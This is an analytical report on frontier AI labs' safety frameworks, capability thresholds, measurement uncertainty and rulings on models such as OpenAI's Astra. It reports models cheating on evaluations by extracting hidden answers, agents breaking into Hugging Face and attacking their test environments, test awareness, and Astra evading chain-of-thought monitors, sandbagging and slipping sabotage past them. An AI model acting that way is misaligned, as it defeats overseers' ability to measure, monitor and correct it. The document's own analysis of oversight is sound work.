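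In 2023, OpenAI also promised a dedicated Preparedness team to do the testing, but the decision-making rules in version 2 do not mention one. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says it still exists.

### The instruction to halt

OpenAI had not worked out its safeguards for Critical models by April 2025, so it committed to "halt further development" of any such model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

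Taken alone, this instruction would let OpenAI resume once it had written the standard, even if it had not built anything. Another passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so a fair reading requires both the written standard and the safeguards. The meaning of "development" is also unclear. In 2023, OpenAI said that a pause should not prevent work that made the model safer. It included no such exemption in 2025, so a literal halt could have stopped some of the research needed to end the pause.

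In version 2 of its framework, published in April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. It had not done so when it designated Astra as Critical under that version on 1 September 2026. OpenAI had not promised the update, so it did not break its word, but it had to apply its most demanding rule without the details it had meant to add.

Two weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had described new controls for Astra. Some training and testing continued because it met the new requirements, while OpenAI kept many other workloads paused until they did. OpenAI could continue the compliant work only if those controls count as a Critical standard. Otherwise, "halt further development" should have stopped that work too once OpenAI forecast that Astra would be Critical. OpenAI did not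 call the controls its Critical standard in the announcement.

### OpenAI's competitor clause

The 2023 version had no competitor clause. In version 2, OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its required safeguards if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable ones. It first has to "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, and then satisfy these conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.
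- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

This is stricter than the clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which set no minimum for the lowered safeguards. But OpenAI's minimum depends on the least careful rival. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to use a model for cyberattacks and a rival's stop 20%. OpenAI could lower its own to 30% and still be more protective than the rival. Only the condition about overall risk could prevent this, and OpenAI would decide whether that condition was met.

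OpenAI can also take rivals into account without using the clause. When its Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are good enough for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including rival models that have crossed the same thresholds. A marginal-risk argument could therefore influence the decision without OpenAI publicly acknowledging it, so outsiders can't rely on announcements that it has used the clause to tell whether competition has weakened its safeguards.

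### A rewrite without a published text

OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its framework. It gave no date for a new version and does not appear to have published one by early December.

One reason for the rewrite was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test in July. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was not monitoring the model involved because it had underestimated what the model could do. Capability thresholds offer little protection in such a case, because a developer that adds safeguards only after recognising a dangerous ability will not add them if it underestimates the model.

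The new monitoring rules cover all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra. They also contain a small pause commitment. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts OpenAI's safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The model's behaviour triggers this pause whatever its measured capability, and the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power an activity uses.

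On 28 September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, and said it was working on a framework to codify this. On 18 November, it again described its safeguards for research, internal use and release in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

These practices may well be better than the April 2025 rules. But until OpenAI puts them in a framework, its amendment procedure doesn't cover them, and outsiders have no change log to compare them with.

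OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet the requirements of California's AI law and the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law.

### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It has published four versions of its framework in 23 months. In version 1.0, from May 2024, the levels covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises the subjects of the February 2025 version as misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's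 aims. Autonomy was no longer a separate domain. With this change, three leading developers had removed or demoted their thresholds for self-replicating AI within about six months. They may have learned the same thing from their tests, but each could also cite the others to justify dropping a safeguard.

At the same time, Google DeepMind weakened its language about pausing. In version 1.0, it said it would put deployment or development on hold, or take additional steps such as more precise tests, if a model reached the warning level before its safeguards were ready. In version 2.0, it said only that its response might involve a hold, and it no longer committed to either option.

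When it introduced version 3.0 of its framework in September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions to identify the threats that warranted the strictest measures. It also promised to decide explicitly whether a risk was acceptable, and added a level for models that could manipulate people on a harmful scale. OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction on a similar risk five months earlier, when it removed persuasion from its own framework.

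Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the latest version found, is dated 17 April 2026. It adds Tracked Capability Levels in some domains and merges the sections on misalignment and machine-learning research. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, welcomes the Tracked Capability Levels and a stronger security standard called Level 2+. The reviewers consider the new governance section thin and say that the company still relies on its own judgement with little outside accountability. They also note that this was the only version the company published without a press release.

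Google DeepMind's framework depends on competitors' actions more broadly than OpenAI's does. Version 2.0 described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that Google DeepMind's own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. The company reasoned that protecting one developer's model does much less good if thieves can steal an equally dangerous one elsewhere. That reasoning is fair for security, but the condition applied to the whole framework and did not require Google DeepMind to confirm what a rival had done or announce a change. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to company policies, Google DeepMind still acknowledges that its security measures deliver their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly.

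### Meta, xAI and numerical triggers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including Meta and xAI. In their 2025 policies, Meta and xAI define a trigger in almost opposite ways, though either company may have amended its policy since.

In February 2025, Meta defined its highest risk level as a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, with a risk that Meta could not mitigate. Meta would stop developing such a model and limit access to a small number of experts. It would not release a model that significantly helped with such a scenario but did not enable it. Because of the word "uniquely", Meta could argue that its model adds little risk if a rival's model already enables the same attack. OpenAI guards against this argument in biology by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, so a dangerous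 model released by a rival in 2026 does not raise the threshold.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained two numerical limits for release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. If continuing to run a system would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe, xAI would temporarily shut it down.

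Numerical limits leave less room for reinterpretation. If a model answers 7% of the restricted queries, xAI can't easily claim that it meets a 5% limit. But the company still chooses the queries, and they measure how often the model refuses, not how dangerous its answers would be. A new model could be ten times more useful to a weapon-maker than its predecessor and pass just as easily. The limit also protects less than it seems to against repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who rephrased a question 20 times would have a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. The dishonesty limit is looser still, since a model could be dishonest in 49% of cases and pass.

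OpenAI has proposed a more direct measure of capability. In a post reported on 1 December 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for common thresholds based on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower value is better. If a model gives each correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter, its perplexity is 4. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before their models passed each threshold. At the first threshold, the focus would be on whether people could still monitor the models, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*.

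Perplexity changes fairly smoothly as models improve, so a developer could see a threshold coming. It is harder to compare between companies, because their models may split text into different pieces. Suppose two models both give the word "unhappy" a probability of one quarter. One treats it as a single piece and has a perplexity of 4. The other splits it into "un" and "happy", gives each a probability of one half, and has a perplexity of 2, although its prediction is no better. Companies could correct for this by measuring per character, but they would also have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen in training.

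InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories are difficult to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. That would make edge testing easy, because a developer could stop just short of the threshold and then make its model more capable by training it to reason for longer. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its own internal code, whereas the Bank of England used a statistic that another organisation compiled.

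### Five frameworks compared

The five developers define their triggers differently, but each makes its own rulings and can amend its own text.

| Developer and version | Wording of the trigger | Who rules | What must stop | Competitor clause | How the text may change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Described abilities, such as AI that accounts for much of a doubling in the pace of AI progress | Anthropic, with outside review of some reports | Development and deployment past the automated-research threshold, if Anthropic has a clear lead or every close rival is careful | Built into the pause commitment | Anthropic amends it and publishes a log |
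| OpenAI, April 2025 | Described abilities at two levels, High and Critical | Chief executive or a person he designates; the board can reverse | Release of a High model without sufficient safeguards; development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified a standard and has sufficient safeguards | Safeguards may fall if a rival lacks comparable ones, subject to conditions | Same process as rulings, with a review at least once a year |
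| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Critical Capability Levels, plus tracked levels in some domains | An internal governance body | Broad deployment until that body approves a safety case | Adoption might depend on other developers (version 2.0) | Google DeepMind amends it |
| Meta, February 2025 | A model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Meta's leadership | Development at the highest risk level; release at the one below | Implied by "uniquely" | Meta amends it |
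| xAI, August 2025 | Answers to 1 in 20 restricted queries, or dishonesty in half of MASK cases | xAI | Release at or above either limit; operation of a system that makes catastrophe materially more likely | None identified | xAI amends it |

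## How uncertain measurement leaves room for judgement

Deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold takes judgement, because the threshold describes what the model could do in the world, while a test shows only what it did on certain tasks under certain conditions. Even a developer with no launch date to meet would need this judgement, since careful testers can get answers that differ by a factor of more than 20 from the same set of runs.

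### How hard the testers try

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the testers stopped too soon. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) studied the difference at the UK's AI Security Institute in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They let six Anthropic and OpenAI models use many more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) than published tests usually allow. Each model had ten runs at every task and could submit up to 999 answers per run. In half of the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct.

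On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the token budget from 1 million to 10 million added about 12 percentage points to the average score, though this figure is rough because it comes from 12 problems. Raising the budget from 64,000 to 5 million produced a similar gain on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields. Nearly doubling the budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test that already allows long runs, added only 0.3 points. A 12-point gain would take Heron from 57% to 69% on its laboratory test, past the 60% at which Marlow had decided to act.

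In earlier data on 71 hacking challenges, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens, so nobody knows how high their scores would have gone. Newer models usually reached higher scores at large token budgets, by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably. A developer that keeps its token budget fixed, perhaps with the legitimate aim of comparing models over time, may therefore understate each new model's abilities by more than the last one's.

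How much feedback a model should get during a test depends on the threat. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated attempts added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, but only 9 when it was not. Someone breaking into a computer finds out almost at once whether an attack has worked, whereas someone trying to grow a virus may wait days. Giving a model this feedback therefore makes sense in a hacking test but could overstate the danger in a biology test.

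*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim without details of the elicitation is only a claim about one test set-up. A framework can require strong elicitation without specifying those details. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 75% for linking its testers' effort to the resources of likely attackers, but notes that the developer specifies neither those resources nor how much computing power it uses for fine-tuning.

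### Too few hard tasks

METR's best-known measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that length. The curve is reliable only if the tests include tasks the model fails. METR (2026) enlarged its test set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a person eight hours or more.

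Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest of these tasks, so few remained that could show the limit of its ability. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimate also depends heavily on the required success rate. The earlier Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A success rate of 50% may be enough for a thief who can keep retrying, but probably not for a company that wants to hand its research over to a model.

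In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR got three very different estimates depending on how it scored the cheating attempts.

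| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as successes | More than 270 | None given |

Discarding the attempts wasn't a neutral choice, because it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. The best choice also depends on whether the threshold concerns software engineering, where stealing the answer is a failure, or hacking, where it shows some skill.

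METR still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, neither of which suggested that the model was far ahead of its rivals. That inference is reasonable, but a judgement based on the trend is least reliable when a model jumps ahead of it, which is when developers most need a threshold to work.

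### When a test is saturated

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer distinguish between them. It also can't rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, since a near-perfect score puts no upper limit on what the model can do. On the forum LessWrong, wunan quotes a critic who complained that all of Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were close to saturation and that the company offered very little other evidence against an imminent acceleration.

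Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey was too small, poorly framed and too coarse in its answer options, and cited its own earlier work on how badly people judge such things. In November, METR reported that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into them and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

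Anthropic's own index of test scores gave a much lower figure. Since October 2025, its models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae reports that an earlier estimate of 1.7 rose when METR included unreleased models. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord read the same scores as a speed-up of about 1.4, because he attributed part of the rise to a one-off jump from a much larger training run. Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves a doubling, so these estimates are close to the threshold but don't settle whether the company has crossed it.

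### From test scores to harm

A developer could elicit a model's full ability on excellent tests and still not know how much damage the model would let someone do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the biggest public attempt to find out, a randomised trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience that ran from June to August 2025. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that modelled the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

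Four people with AI help (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%, though chance could explain the difference. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

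These results do not show that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few participants succeeded in either group that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Some novices also made poor use of the models. Four in ten never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, and it applies only to models from mid-2025.

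But the trial does show that a high score on a biology test can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in the lab. Similar doubts apply to software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that, unlike most real work, METR's tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents and rarely penalise mistakes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in practice than the forecasts and benchmarks suggest. Tests can also understate what models can do. Rodriguez notes METR's observation that progress on mathematics tests had barely sped up while AI was helping to solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

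### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments on 37 publicly downloadable models. The researchers found signs of test awareness that persisted after they reworded the prompts, and could strengthen or weaken that awareness by altering the models' internal activity. They warn that safety claims can mislead if evaluators don't specify which kind of awareness they measured.

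A developer could respond by training or steering its models to mention tests less often, but it could halve the number of such remarks without making its results any more trustworthy. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) argues that the overall rate of these remarks is a poor target, because a model can think about a test in several ways that affect its behaviour differently. For example, a model may be more willing to comply with a harmful request if it thinks the request is testing its abilities rather than its ethics.

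METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment. The model also cheated, in ways that would have raised its scores rather than hidden an ability. METR took some comfort from how openly it misbehaved, because if OpenAI could catch this, it could probably catch worse. METR might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean result can therefore mean either that a model is safe or that it is good at taking tests, and more tests of the same kind won't distinguish between the two.

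### How the buffer depends on the testing interval

Even an accurate result soon goes out of date. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time for time horizons at roughly four months. At that rate, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.7 between tests three months apart, and about 2.8 between tests six months apart.

Suppose Marlow wants to be sure of acting before its models reach a time horizon of 40 hours. If it tests every three months, it has to act when a model reaches about 24 hours, and if it tests every six months, about 14. If it switches to six months but keeps the 24-hour trigger, a model at 23 hours will pass, and the next one it tests could be at 65. Marlow would have exceeded 40 hours a little over three months after the first test and gone almost another three without knowing it. Anthropic made the same change of interval in version 2.0, when it also dropped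 its fixed buffer.

This calculation assumes that Marlow measures the horizon correctly. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the top of METR's interval under its usual method was about 3.5 times the central estimate. To allow for an error of that size as well, Marlow would have to divide 14 hours by 3.5 and act at 4 hours, a tenth of the level it fears. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed that point in late 2025. Developers have an understandable reason to choose a narrower buffer, since one this wide would require action far below the feared level, but a narrower one works only if the estimate happens to be accurate.

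### Two burdens of proof

When a result is unclear, developers can reach opposite decisions about the same model depending on what they have to prove. A developer could act only when the evidence shows that a model has crossed the threshold, or it could act unless the evidence rules that out, which was Anthropic's approach in version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

In another invented example, Marlow's tests flag 80% of models that have crossed a threshold and wrongly flag 10% of those that haven't. Before testing, Marlow thinks it equally likely that Heron has or hasn't crossed. If the tests don't flag Heron, the chance that it has crossed anyway is:

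(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 18%

If they do flag it, the same method gives 89%. Suppose each rule asks for 95% confidence.

| Test result | Chance that Heron has crossed | Act when crossing is shown | Act unless crossing is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not flagged | 18% | No new safeguards | New safeguards |
| Flagged | 89% | No new safeguards | New safeguards |

With tests this weak, the rule determines the outcome whatever the result. Real evidence can be just as indecisive. If Marlow defined "significant" help as doubling a novice's chance of success, the laboratory trial's range of 0.74 to 2.62 would not settle whether the models had crossed the threshold.

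The rules also differ in whether they give Marlow a reason to improve its tests. Under the first, Marlow gains nothing from better elicitation, which can only produce more flags. Under the second, better elicitation lets it avoid unnecessary safeguards. If Marlow cut the share of dangerous models that its tests miss from 20% to 4%, an unflagged Heron would have only a 4% chance of having crossed the threshold, and Marlow could release it without new safeguards. Until the tests improve, though, the second rule requires Marlow to add safeguards to every harmless model as well.

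Under the second rule, the decision still depends on the developer's starting estimate. If Marlow had started by assuming a 10% chance that Heron had crossed the threshold, the original weak tests would have lowered that to 2%, low enough to rule out crossing. Marlow would have reached a different decision with the same tests. METR made this kind of judgement when it used the long-term trend for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR was open about doing so, but a developer could choose a low starting figure because it wants to launch.

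### Telling honest uncertainty from convenient uncertainty

Every choice described so far has at least one respectable justification, so a lenient ruling alone reveals little about a developer's motives. Knowing when the developer made its choices is more useful. Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial and their analysis plan before they knew who had received AI help. They later made the passing mark for virus production five times easier, but they still didn't know who was in which group, so they could not have picked the change to favour either. A developer would earn similar trust if it fixed its token budget, its treatment of cheating and its starting assumptions before testing a model, but not if it settled them after seeing the scores.

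Outsiders could also compare the effort behind different tests. If Marlow allows 10 million tokens per problem for the mathematics score in its launch announcement but only 1 million for its hacking test, it knows how to get stronger results from the model and has chosen not to in the hacking test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing scores across a range of budgets, which would show whether a developer stopped increasing the budget while scores were still rising.

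Over time, honest mistakes should sometimes favour release and sometimes count against it. METR's review of the February risk report found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative, which made its conclusion look stronger. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* takes into account the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, but keeps METR's criticism of the argument. A single miscount could easily be an accident, but it would be much harder to believe that of ten errors that all favoured release.

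Anthropic said in its August risk report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers, according to Rodriguez. Anthropic's statement was literally true, but it could still lead readers to expect a much lower figure. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

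On the other hand, outsiders know this because Anthropic gave METR access to its data for 11 weeks. A company trying to preserve a convenient doubt would be unlikely to do that. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most persuasive. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His reasons are plausible, but a company with something to hide could give the same ones, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

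## How developers have ruled on whether a model crossed a threshold

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time on 22 May 2025, the day it released Claude Opus 4. The threshold concerned giving people with basic technical backgrounds help with weapons. Anthropic had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed it. It said it could not rule this out for Opus 4, but did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold.

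Part of the evidence was a trial in which participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. But someone with a good plan may still be unable to make the weapon, and in a laboratory trial that summer, Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit from models of the same generation. Opus 4 may therefore have been below the threshold. Anthropic called its decision precautionary and provisional, so it could return to weaker safeguards if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

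OpenAI made a similar ruling eight weeks later about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but treated it as High in biology anyway. It had expected this and, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), set out stronger safeguards and security controls in June 2025 as its models approached the threshold. In February 2026 it made its first precautionary High ruling in cybersecurity, for the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex, though critics complained that OpenAI lacked the safeguards required to use the model internally.

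In all three cases, the developer released the model on the day it announced the ruling, with safeguards it had already prepared. Saying "we cannot rule it out" is also fairly convenient for a company, because it justifies the safeguards without conceding that the product is dangerous and somewhat reduces the urgency of an expensive study that might settle the question. More than a year after its first High ruling in biology, OpenAI still described the rating as precautionary for its newest model.

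### Three rulings that Claude was below a threshold

Less than nine months after Opus 4, Anthropic had a similar doubt about a different ability but reached the opposite decision. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower of its two thresholds for automated research, which is the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that confidently ruling out this ability required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like".

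Version 2.2 of the policy was still in force, so Anthropic had the burden of proof. The two rulings differ in degree, since Anthropic said that ruling out the research threshold was getting harder, not that it had become impossible. But a subjective case is weak, and a stricter reader of the same policy could have treated Opus 4.6 as having crossed the threshold.

The ruling mattered less than it might have because Anthropic did much of what crossing the threshold would have required. In that event, the policy called for a written case identifying the main risks from a model with misaligned goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. It had promised such a report for any model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, so that it would not have to rely solely on its reading of the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle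 a threshold that nobody can measure well, because the protection no longer depends on the ruling. However, Anthropic had taken on this commitment voluntarily, and the threshold didn't oblige it to continue.

The next case depended more on wording. In its system card of 9 June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5, without its safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced people who wanted to cause harm. It also ruled that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. If a weapons programme needed six leading specialists and had five, a model that made those five much faster would give significant help. To cross the threshold under the wording Anthropic had adopted two weeks earlier, the model would have to stand in for the sixth.

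Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5 is much harder to reconcile with version 2.2, which counted such a speed-up at some state programmes, so the amendment may well have decided the result. The amended threshold may still describe the danger better, because a missing specialist could be the real obstacle for most groups. But here too, Anthropic could have published an assessment against both versions.

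In September, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Its threshold for automated research required a sustained doubling in the pace of progress, and Anthropic found none. These findings are compatible, because if the work Claude led had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, research would have gone 1/(1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. For research to go twice as fast on this calculation, Claude would have to lead 50% of the work. The calculation is crude because Claude also speeds up work that people lead, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

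Other evidence, including METR's later figure of 1.97 and Anthropic's own index of test scores, suggested a speed-up much closer to two. The word "sustained" gave Anthropic more discretion, since even a clear doubling has to last a while before it counts. Anthropic could also have based its ruling on a forecast, as it did two months later, if it had believed one in September.

In mid-August, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). At the time, OpenAI was still deciding whether a model had crossed a threshold, a process that had already slowed its work.

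### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

After a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August 2026. It could not rule out that the model had Critical ability in cybersecurity, and it announced this the next day. It began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about its plan to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

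The firmer ruling came on 1 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that several of the scores behind it were less informative than they looked. Even at its lowest reasoning effort, Astra got full marks on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. But it may have learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one and broke in through that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two unreported flaws.

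OpenAI's experts then gave Astra a widely used browser and a widely used operating system to attack. The experts could supervise but not suggest ideas, and Astra could split the work among up to 64 copies of itself. After 29 hours, it broke through the browser's defences and ran its own code on the computer. The experts found that the version they had given it lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to attack that release, which took another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to get from an ordinary user account to full control.

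The security company Irregular got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its attacks worked on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

OpenAI chose the stricter classification, although the evidence was open to dispute. The first of its two criteria for Critical requires exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems", and its own experts had demonstrated two. A company that wanted the looser classification could have argued that two is not many, or quoted Irregular on the fully hardened targets, and it would have been hard to prove wrong. Of the rulings discussed here, this one went most clearly against the developer's immediate commercial interest.

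OpenAI first called Astra Critical in the same announcement that declared its safeguards sufficient for release, by which point the label could no longer delay the release. This timing mattered less because OpenAI's framework also calls for extra safeguards on models that it forecasts will reach Critical. The company had started adding them on 7 August, when it said it could not rule out the threshold. It released Astra to a first group of customers 27 days later, on 3 September.

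### Were Astra's safeguards in place?

OpenAI needed sufficient safeguards both to develop Astra and to release it. Its Safety Advisory Group recommended approval, and its leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient for release. The internal report is confidential, but OpenAI published a summary.

| Danger | Safeguards OpenAI reported | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals the model | Encrypted copies, tighter access and isolated networks | OpenAI did not present these controls as the Critical standard its framework calls for |
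| The model takes harmful actions inside OpenAI | Monitoring whenever Astra uses tools; alignment tests and a restricted trial before wider internal use | Some experimental training runs were still on hold at the start of September |
| Customers misuse the model | Training to refuse, automatic blocking, account bans and restricted access to advanced hacking abilities | OpenAI's own searches had found new jailbreaks, and it was still testing the fixes |
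| The model takes harmful actions while working for customers | Monitors that read its reasoning and can stop a task | The monitors can act too late and cannot automatically pause some requests made through the programming interface |

OpenAI had safeguards against each danger, and the evidence for them was strongest for misuse. Before OpenAI added the outer layers of protection, Astra refused 91.5% of a set of jailbreak attempts about hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private companies tried to break the full system with help that an ordinary attacker would not have, such as feedback on which layer had blocked them. None found a jailbreak serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria. The standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests for demonstration exploits, compared with 92% for the version for vetted defenders.

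OpenAI had less convincing evidence about how Astra behaves of its own accord. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult hacking tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra never did. On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI amended the system card to clarify how this test related to Astra's training and to warn that observing no failures does not establish reliability. Those caveats should have been in the first version, because readers had been using it to judge a release already under way.

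OpenAI's monitoring of Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, had also become a weaker safeguard. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra could control this text better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to write anything incriminating in it. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI argued that Astra breaks rules less often, so the monitors have less to catch. That argument is fair if the alignment tests are accurate, but OpenAI had to qualify that part of its evidence a week later.

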